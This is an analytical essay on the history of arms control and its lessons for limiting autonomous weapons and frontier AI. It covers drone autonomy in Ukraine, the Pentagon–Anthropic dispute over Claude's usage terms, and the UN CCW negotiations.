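The treaty provided no inspectors and hardly needed any. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. A navy might hide a little extra tonnage, but not enough to matter.

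The navies soon began competing in cruisers instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers too, but by then opponents within the Japanese navy were attacking the whole system. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the system at the end of 1936. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* says that Japan wanted to end the ratios and had asked the other powers to terminate the treaty jointly, but none had agreed. The newspaper report *Full Security* quotes the Japanese government's complaint that its inferior ratio was "detrimental to our national prestige".

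Japan left openly and followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure, so better inspection would not have saved the treaty. It ended because Japan would no longer accept a permanently smaller share. An AI agreement that preserved an American lead would give China a similar grievance.

### Why states refuse inspection

The same powers also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. The usual explanation is that each feared the others would cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors go wherever they like. They argue that states refuse such access because inspectors would learn too much about things other than compliance.

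Between the wars, a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so only inspectors could have verified a limit on air forces. The Allies had inspected Germany after 1919, and it had worked. But Britain refused to be inspected itself, because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low. It was particularly worried about France finding out, because it had promised to defend France against a German attack and inspection would have shown that the promise was worth very little. Inspection can therefore strain relations between allies as well as between enemies.

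Coe and Vaynman turn the argument into two conditions. The first is that secret arming must not pay. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, this means:

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects it if it has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying. S is the reward for keeping the agreement, which a side that cheats loses when it is caught or its new weapons become known.

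Suppose λ = 0.2, G = 100, k = 2 and S = 30. The other side then needs at least a 50% chance of detecting a programme in each period. That minimum rises to 83% if the weapon is more decisive (G = 140), and to about 90% if G stays at 100 but cheating works faster (λ = 0.3).

The second condition is that inspection must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If inspection reveals that much at a detection rate of 70%, a deal is possible in the first example, at any rate between 50% and 70%, and impossible in the other two. If inspection revealed only whether a side was cheating, the two sides could always reach a deal in this model, however tempting it was to cheat.

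Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. To prove this, it would have had to give inspectors access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also protected Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to organise a coup. Saddam obstructed the inspectors, American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

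### Missiles, satellites and inspectors

Agreements that each side can check from outside avoid the problem altogether. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear delivery systems. By 1972 they had much better satellites, which Coe and Vaynman credit for the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day as the freeze, limited each country to two missile-defence sites. Both countries promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide missiles from them.

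In 1983 satellites detected a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the ABM Treaty, and Soviet leaders eventually admitted the violation. But SALT I counted launchers because they were easy to see, and it did not limit warheads. Both sides fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted a wider missile defence.

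Medium-range missiles were harder to check because they were smaller and travelled on trucks. In talks that began in 1980, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused. American officials gradually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen American stealth technology and radar.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used a narrower method, in which inspectors watched a single missile factory in each country. A sensor could show whether a missile leaving the site was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring neutrons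 from their warheads. Proposals for inspecting AI data centres also seek to answer one question without exposing everything else.

Soviet politicians had changed their minds as well. They decided that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

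China was also an obstacle to replacing the last agreement, New START. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and allowed on-site inspections. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). President Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, but China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. In November the three countries' leaders promised to talk about nuclear risks but announced no negotiations on limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

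Coe and Vaynman are better at explaining which limits were possible than why the superpowers wanted them. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, sees the Cold War agreements partly as a way for the superpowers to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that the Nixon administration sought disarmament, stability and advantage at once in the ABM Treaty. Governments that want a lead over their rivals can still have reasons to negotiate.

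### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, went much further than the missile agreements but had far weaker checks. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work on vaccines and other protection. It has no inspectors, and a state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear arsenal left it little use for them.

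The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme had existed. Some of those who ran it had apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

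The equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and satellite images don't show which it is being used for, so inspectors would have to enter drug companies and military laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, arguing that inspections would expose its defensive research and companies' secrets without reliably catching cheats. The draft failed both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions. A government could use AI companies as similar cover for a military programme.

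### Bans led by like-minded states

Sweden began pressing for a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1986, later with strong support from the International Committee of the Red Cross. In 1995 the members of the CCW adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, and their transfer. It allows lasers for measuring distance and guiding weapons, even if they sometimes blind people by accident. The United States and China, which had both developed blinding lasers, later joined the protocol, as did Russia. Nobody inspects for compliance, but no army is known to have blinded soldiers systematically with such weapons.

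The ban was easy to keep because armies gave up little. With the figures used earlier (λ = 0.2, k = 2 and S = 30), a ban on a weapon worth 40 or less to a cheat would need no monitoring. It also helped that no army yet depended on these lasers and no large industry was selling them.

Landmines were already in arsenals around the world. When the CCW's members could agree only on restrictions, Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban to negotiate one outside the CCW. In December 1997, 122 states signed the resulting treaty in Ottawa. Parties may not use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, and they report on their progress every year. More than 160 states eventually joined and destroyed over 55 million mines, but the United States, China and Russia did not join.

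Russia then laid mines on an enormous scale in Ukraine. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty, and Finland announced its own decision two weeks later. All five countries gave formal notice that summer, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Their governments argued that mines would slow an invasion while reinforcements arrived, and that they could not safely give up a weapon that Russia was using freely. Finland, which shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, had joined only in 2012 and had destroyed about a million mines.

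Coe and Vaynman's argument explains little about this case. Finland left the mine ban treaty because Russia, the country it feared, had never joined, not because it suspected other members of hiding mines. A ban among allies is riskier for members that border the enemy than for those far away, though the difference is hardly noticeable until the enemy becomes dangerous. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so geography alone does not explain Finland's decision.

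The exit clause also encouraged these states to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, and a country that is at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine, already at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. A frontline state that thinks it might one day need mines therefore has reason to leave before a war, when leaving looks most provocative. An allied agreement not to build certain autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty if Russia kept building them. The allies could reduce it by giving frontline members other means of defence, or by agreeing in advance when a rival's conduct would release everyone.

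### CoCom and the politics of denial

From 1949 to 1994, Western governments also tried to keep military technology from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). This informal body in Paris, which had 17 members by the end, including Japan, kept common lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. All members had to agree to any exception. But CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone, and each member enforced the controls through its own licensing laws.

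CoCom's members disagreed about how much trade to give up. During the Korean War they imposed stricter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain, which wanted the trade, dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 over American objections, and most other members followed. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology in a pipeline for Soviet gas. His ban went beyond CoCom's lists. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted it within months.

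The worst breach was by companies in two member countries. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines and their controls, describing them in the paperwork as simpler equipment. Shipyards could use the machines to make quieter submarine propellers. When the sale became public in 1987, American politicians smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol, and Congress imposed sanctions on both companies. Experts still disagree about how much the machines helped, since Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter.

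Export controls do not need the rival's consent, so allies can use them without having to inspect an enemy. They have to check one another's companies instead, and a single seller can supply what the others withhold. CoCom, the US-led export-control group of the Cold War, probably added to the Soviet Union's lag in computing, though central planning also caused much of it. CoCom did not stop the Soviet Union from building tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. Its members disbanded it after the Cold War, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales. Today's controls on AI chips also depend on cooperation among a few supplier countries.

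### Do nuclear comparisons mislead?

Several AI executives have proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but they are smuggled, and Chinese companies may learn to make them. A country also either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from bodies that set common standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. They accept that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but consider this unproven.

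Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that many do not depend on the two being closely alike. Some use nuclear history to learn what would fail. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed in the Baruch Plan to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, apparently because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. Fujimoto and Benz value the nuclear record because it is the longest record of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify. But they concede that nuclear inspectors relied on physical measurements, and that researchers have no equally trusted way to predict harmful behaviour by an AI system.

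Horowitz and Kahn's objection is strongest against plans to keep AI from spreading. CoCom is a better precedent for those plans because it also covered computers and other goods that civilian industry wanted. The lessons of the naval treaty, the landmine ban and the biological weapons convention don't depend on AI resembling nuclear weapons either.

### How the new technologies compare

Four conditions mattered repeatedly in these cases. In the table, "good" means that a feature makes a limit easier to agree and keep.

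| | Battleships in 1922 | Autonomous weapons | Offensive cyber tools | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders count it? | Good: years of work in open shipyards | Mixed: they can count airframes, but not the software | Poor: little to see before an attack | Mixed: they can estimate chips and data centres, but not what runs on them |
| Would secret cheating be decisive? | Good: a few extra ships would not win a war | Mixed: a few drones matter little, but an update could convert thousands | Mixed: a tool can do great damage, but loses its value once the target repairs the flaw | Poor if a short lead is lasting, better if rivals soon catch up |
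| How many parties must join? | Good: five | Poor: many states can build cheap drones | Poor: many states, and criminals will not sign | Good for now: most leading developers are American or Chinese |
| Is civilian use separable? | Good: merchant ships look different | Mixed: large attack drones stand out, small ones use commercial parts | Poor: defenders search for the same flaws | Poor: one model can serve a hospital and an army |

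A limit on chips could repeat the weakness of SALT I, although frontier AI may look more promising to limit than autonomous weapons or cyber tools. Under SALT I, the superpowers counted launchers and then put more warheads on each one. AI companies can similarly get more capability out of each chip by improving their algorithms.

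## Why are armed forces building autonomous weapons?

Russia and Ukraine already depend on drones, whereas no army depended on blinding lasers when states banned them. Both countries are adding software that lets a drone finish an attack alone, because of jamming, the limits of human reaction speed, the value of cheap weapons in large numbers and, especially in Ukraine, a shortage of soldiers.

### Jamming

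A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. Jamming can block that link, often just before impact. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have "target lock". The operator marks a target on the screen, and the software follows it through the video and corrects the drone's course, even if the signal is lost.

Target lock also helps where there is no jamming. A steep dive can break the Starlink satellite connection of the Hornet, a mid-range attack drone, former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko told Business Insider in an interview retold in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*. On another Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*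 (2026).

The best available figures on hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It reports that autonomous navigation raises drones' success rate from about 10–20% to 70–80%. An army needs about 1.3 drones per hit at a 75% success rate, compared with nearly seven at 15%. A drone with autonomous navigation is therefore cheaper per hit unless it costs more than five times as much as one without it.

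These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell. A success can also mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than hitting a chosen point.

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million it built that year. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the army wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million (Breaking Defense, 2025). It is unclear how close the army came to that goal.

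### Speed, numbers and soldiers

Russia's newer Geran drones, which descend from the Iranian Shahed, have jet engines and leave air defences less time to react, Bondar says in an interview with Шарашенідзе (*Катерина Бондар*). Bondar adds that Russia launches the drones in waves because a single one changes little. By late September, Ukraine was shooting down 55% of the jet drones (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains that software can steer a weapon when an operator would have to respond within fractions of a second. There are figures for the effect of terminal guidance, but no comparable ones for the effect of faster reactions.

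Launching drones in large numbers exhausts the other side's defences. In August 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine should raise the number of long-range drones it sends into Russia from just over 300 a day to 1,000 (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). A piloted drone needs a trained person and a working radio channel for its whole flight, so an army that wants to use thousands at once has good reason to automate some of the work.

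Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that one Ukrainian unit, Lasar's Group, has given a single operator control of a raid by five bomber drones. According to CSIS, soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, whereas they once needed many hours of flying.

An army can remove soldiers from danger without reducing the number it needs. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry. People steered all the machines from a distance, so the attack protected soldiers but still needed many of them as operators.

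### Who chose the target?

Target lock alone does not make a drone an autonomous weapon, because a person has already selected the target. Ukrainian officials and soldiers generally say that people still choose the targets. Zhluktenko said in August that all the systems on the battlefield largely kept a person in control. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard called the current stage "task-level autonomy". On 30 November Bondar still thought the technology fell short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

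Some Russian weapons seem to have gone further. On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that had an autonomous guidance system. Kryzhanivska writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, using widely available computers that cost about $100. But an interviewee in LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("It is already impossible to stop development", 2026) thought it was too early to speak of mass use by Russia.

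Nobody outside the two armies can say how many strikes have taken place without a person choosing the target. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single weapon may switch between human approval and automatic attack depending on the mission. Wreckage can therefore show what a drone was able to do, but not always which setting its operator had used. The Zaporizhzhia drone was unusual because it had no antenna for remote control.

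In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack air bases. Some drones lost their signal, and Ukraine said that these used AI to continue along a planned route and that their warheads armed themselves when they detected a target. Ukraine reported hitting 41 aircraft, but it is unclear how many of those strikes a pilot still controlled.

### The main national programmes

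The US Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years but reportedly delivered only hundreds in that time. Under a plan the Pentagon published in December 2025, a second programme, Drone Dominance, would buy 30,000 small attack drones at $5,000 each in its first round and 150,000 at $2,300 each in its last. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon has since added a $500 million competition for longer-range strike drones. Human pilots will still fly many of the small drones, so these totals are not counts of autonomous weapons.

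On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will build autonomous and robotic systems and supply them to the rest of the armed forces. A four-star officer will lead the command, which will join 11 existing combatant commands, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Hegseth said the United States now needed "both quality and quantity". *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will also set up its own component of the command.

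Funding for autonomous systems is less certain than the command. In the same speech, Hegseth urged Congress to pass a $350 billion defence package through reconciliation, according to Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command*. The $50 billion he wants for these systems depends on that procedure, but Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that handles defence spending, has said Congress has no time left to use it.

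Zelenskyy, citing internal Russian documents, says Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet drones and loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target). Bondar says almost 70% of the electronics in Russian weapons come from Western companies and reach Russia through intermediaries.

Ukraine buys much of its autonomous technology as separate modules that fit many kinds of drone. Each module is a small computer with encrypted software and sometimes a camera. Ukrainian companies train small AI models on small sets of images, so they can update the models quickly when Russian forces change their camouflage. Russia can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, according to CSIS, but encryption makes the software much harder to copy.

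China publishes no comparable breakdown of its spending. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* describes a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests issued since 2022. The researchers found prototypes for piloting unmanned combat vehicles and for identifying and striking targets on land, at sea and in space. They suggest that China's leaders may also want such systems because they distrust their officers. More than half of the most senior officers have lost their posts since 2022. If so, China's leaders would still have a reason to build autonomous weapons even if the United States stopped building them.

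Israel has the longest experience with autonomous weapons. Its Harpy, in use since the late 1980s, searches for enemy radar and dives into it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the Harpy's behaviour fairly predictable because it follows one simple kind of signal. They also list Lavender, an Israeli AI system that helps commanders pick targets.

Among NATO's European members, Estonia produces the THeMIS ground robot, which has seen combat in Ukraine, and Turkey has deployed the Kargu loitering munition. In February 2025 the German company Helsing announced that it would make 6,000 HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine, with onboard AI to resist jamming. Europe is thus developing autonomous weapons partly through aid to Ukraine, before most European armies have bought them in large numbers.

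### Pressure from allies

A state that sees no need for autonomous weapons may still adopt them because its allies have. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a possible split between AI "haves" and "have-nots". If AI becomes necessary for fighting, allies without it will contribute less to joint operations, and allies with it will have to do more and may resent the extra burden. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few precision-guided bombs or had not trained to use them, so a handful of allies did most of the bombing.

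The need for speed adds to the pressure to build autonomous weapons. Allied forces need shared data and equipment that can communicate, and an army that waits for a person to approve each step may hold up the others. Allies also consult each other before making decisions, and fast-moving combat may leave no time for this. A small member's government could lose its chance to influence a decision.

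States that abstain from autonomous weapons can still contribute air bases, supplies or mine clearance. They can also restrict allies that do not abstain. In a survey the article cites, 72% of people in Germany and 74% in South Korea opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52% in the United States. Germany and South Korea together host more than 60,000 American troops, and either government might forbid them to use such weapons from its territory.

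The pressure on smaller allies to build autonomous weapons depends on what the strongest ally does. If the United States builds its forces around autonomous systems, smaller allies will find it hard to stay out. If all the allies adopted the same limit together, none would become a burden on the rest by following it, though they would still face Russia or China.

### Could the machines start a war?

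Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous weapon guarding a tense border. It mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side also has automated defences, they may treat the return fire as an attack, and the fighting could spread before anyone in either capital knows about it.

Speed is most dangerous when the systems also tend to hit back harder. Suppose each side answers within two seconds, using 10% more force than it just received. After 30 replies, which take at most a minute, the force is about 17 times greater than at the start. If each reply is 10% weaker instead, the force drops to about 4% of its starting level. Similarly, Richardson's arms levels grew without limit once reactions outweighed fatigue.

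Scharre has warned of a "flash war", a military equivalent of the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped push the Dow Jones share index down by almost 1,000 points within minutes that day, before it recovered. A stock exchange can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but no outside authority could suspend a battle between two countries' machines.

AI systems also tend to fail in places unlike those where their developers trained and tested them. A model tested in Europe might perform badly in the tropics, and its operators might not notice until they were relying on it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that uncertainty about how well these weapons work may itself intensify the arms race, because governments would rather overestimate them than invest too little.

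The war in Ukraine provides little evidence about whether autonomous weapons cause accidental escalation, since Russia and Ukraine were at full-scale war before these weapons arrived. Unmanned systems can make a crisis less dangerous. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying it would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But that drone was unarmed and people were controlling it. Leaders may also take more risks when none of their own soldiers could die.

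### The case in favour

Some roboticists, notably Ronald Arkin, have argued that machines could follow the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers, because a machine need not shoot first to save itself. Ukraine's experience offers some evidence that autonomy can make attacks more precise, since an army that sends one or two drones at a target instead of eight or nine should have fewer go astray. That benefit depends on who is using the drones. The Zaporizhzhia drone killed civilians even though its guidance software had worked more or less as its makers intended.

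The argument that autonomous weapons help defenders is stronger. An invader of Taiwan would have to cross roughly 130 kilometres of sea in large, visible ships. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to fill the strait with unmanned systems to gain about a month for other forces to arrive. The Baltic states would also need to hold off a much larger army until reinforcements came. They left the mine ban treaty for much the same reason and would probably be reluctant to give up autonomous weapons.

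Cheap drones could thus give defenders the advantage, which in Jervis's account makes arms races milder. But the same drones can also attack, so a large stock of them might not reassure Beijing or Moscow. It is also unclear whether smaller states would win a contest of numbers. CSIS reports that China has banned sales of key drone parts to Ukraine, while Bondar says that Ukrainian and Russian manufacturers both still buy Chinese components, and that China's suppliers learn from their orders what modern war requires.

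LB.ua's interviewee compares developing autonomous weapons to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. On this view, countries with the best autonomous weapons will be safe as long as they keep their lead, and stopping would let Russia overtake them. The comparison seems weak because a lead in weapons that run on $100 computers may not last, and because drones do not threaten the certain destruction that makes nuclear weapons a deterrent.

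Many people who build or use autonomous weapons are uneasy about them. Robert Brovdi, the head of Ukraine's drone forces, has said that "humanity is losing control" of AI in warfare, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine drone chief targeted by $20 million Russian bounty*. But Ukraine can hardly stop using these weapons while Russia continues to use them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Armed forces use frontier models to analyse intelligence and plan operations, while most drones run small programs. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who could set limits on the military use of frontier models. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. It refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, according to National Law Review's *The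 D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude "for any lawful purpose", Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026) reported.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to control them. His company, Anthropic, offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability, but the Pentagon did not accept.

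On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Within hours, American forces were reportedly using Anthropic's model Claude in operations against Iran, because it was already part of their planning software. In March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed from Pentagon systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

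Hegseth had relied on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on them. The first applies to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. In August a federal judge in California ruled that a company enforcing its contract terms in good faith did not fit that description, and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026).

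The second law covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two to one. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now penalise any contractor for enforcing lawful limits that the government disliked.

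The second designation remains in force. The Pentagon planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

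The Pentagon and Anthropic disagree about what Anthropic forbids. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on 20 November that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. In his statement, Amodei names only the two exceptions and lists operational planning among the Pentagon's existing uses of Claude.

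OpenAI signed a replacement deal on the day of the February announcement. Its contracts also forbid using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI runs its models for the Pentagon only in data centres, which it says keeps them from being built into weapons. But a model in a data centre could help choose a weapon's targets, and it is hard to tell how much the two companies' terms differ in practice.

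Limits on frontier models would do little to slow the spread of terminal guidance, which does not need such models. Limits could matter more for command and planning, but a single company has little power to impose them when the Pentagon can turn to its competitors. Allied governments that buy the same models could strengthen the limits by writing them into their own contracts, though they would be asking for terms that the Pentagon, the alliance's largest military customer, has refused to accept from Anthropic.

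## What limits on autonomous weapons have states agreed, and why is there no treaty?

Since 2014, governments have also met at the United Nations in Geneva to discuss limits on autonomous weapons that would apply to all armed forces. They have no treaty yet, but they have an agreed description of these weapons, a non-binding list of rules that a future agreement might contain, and a plan to work on that agreement until the end of 2028.

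### How one government can stop the rest

The CCW is a short general treaty with five protocols on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, but the CCW's 128 parties adopt protocols by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol by objecting. A government may well object even to a protocol it would not have to accept, because other states would still judge its weapons by the standard the protocol sets.

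The same rule covers procedure. Russia held up the opening day of the CCW members' November 2026 meeting in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

The veto encourages countries with advanced weapons to take part in the CCW, since they would be reluctant to join a forum where others could outvote them. Its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. But the veto has also slowed progress. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the CCW has passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. CCW members did, however, adopt a protocol in 2003 on clearing explosives left behind by wars.

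### What the experts agreed

The CCW's members decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 the members set up a formal group of government experts, which in 2019 agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In 2023 the members asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or something weaker, so the experts could discuss rules without deciding whether they would be binding.

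Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over the next three years. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thought the group might well fail to agree, because states disagreed about how to define the weapons and how to keep people in control of them. But the group adopted the elements by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026.

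The elements have two tiers. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. The second tier would keep other autonomous weapons legal but set rules on human control, legal review and accountability.

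The table draws on summaries by the chair and delegates in a UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and on Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

| Subject | What states agreed | What they removed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | No systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Ethical considerations, and international law beyond humanitarian law |
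| Human role | "Control and human judgment", as needed to comply with the law | How this works in practice |
| Reducing risk | Measures throughout a weapon's life; people must be able to understand its use and likely effects | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability; references to design and development |
| Legal review | States review new weapons under their existing obligations | When to review a weapon again after modifying it |
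| Accountability | People remain responsible | How to apply this in practice |

Most of the removals came on the last day, when American and Russian diplomats made their changes over about 15 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in RTVI's *Смерть от тысячи порезов* ("Death by a thousand cuts", 2026). The diplomats also removed a requirement that a person check AI-selected targets before a strike. Each of the two countries had brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and small delegations could not keep up with the amendments.

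The definition is more precise than earlier ones. A system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if it can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, In den Bosch stressed that this depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can attack without a pilot's approval therefore seems to count even when a pilot approves every strike.

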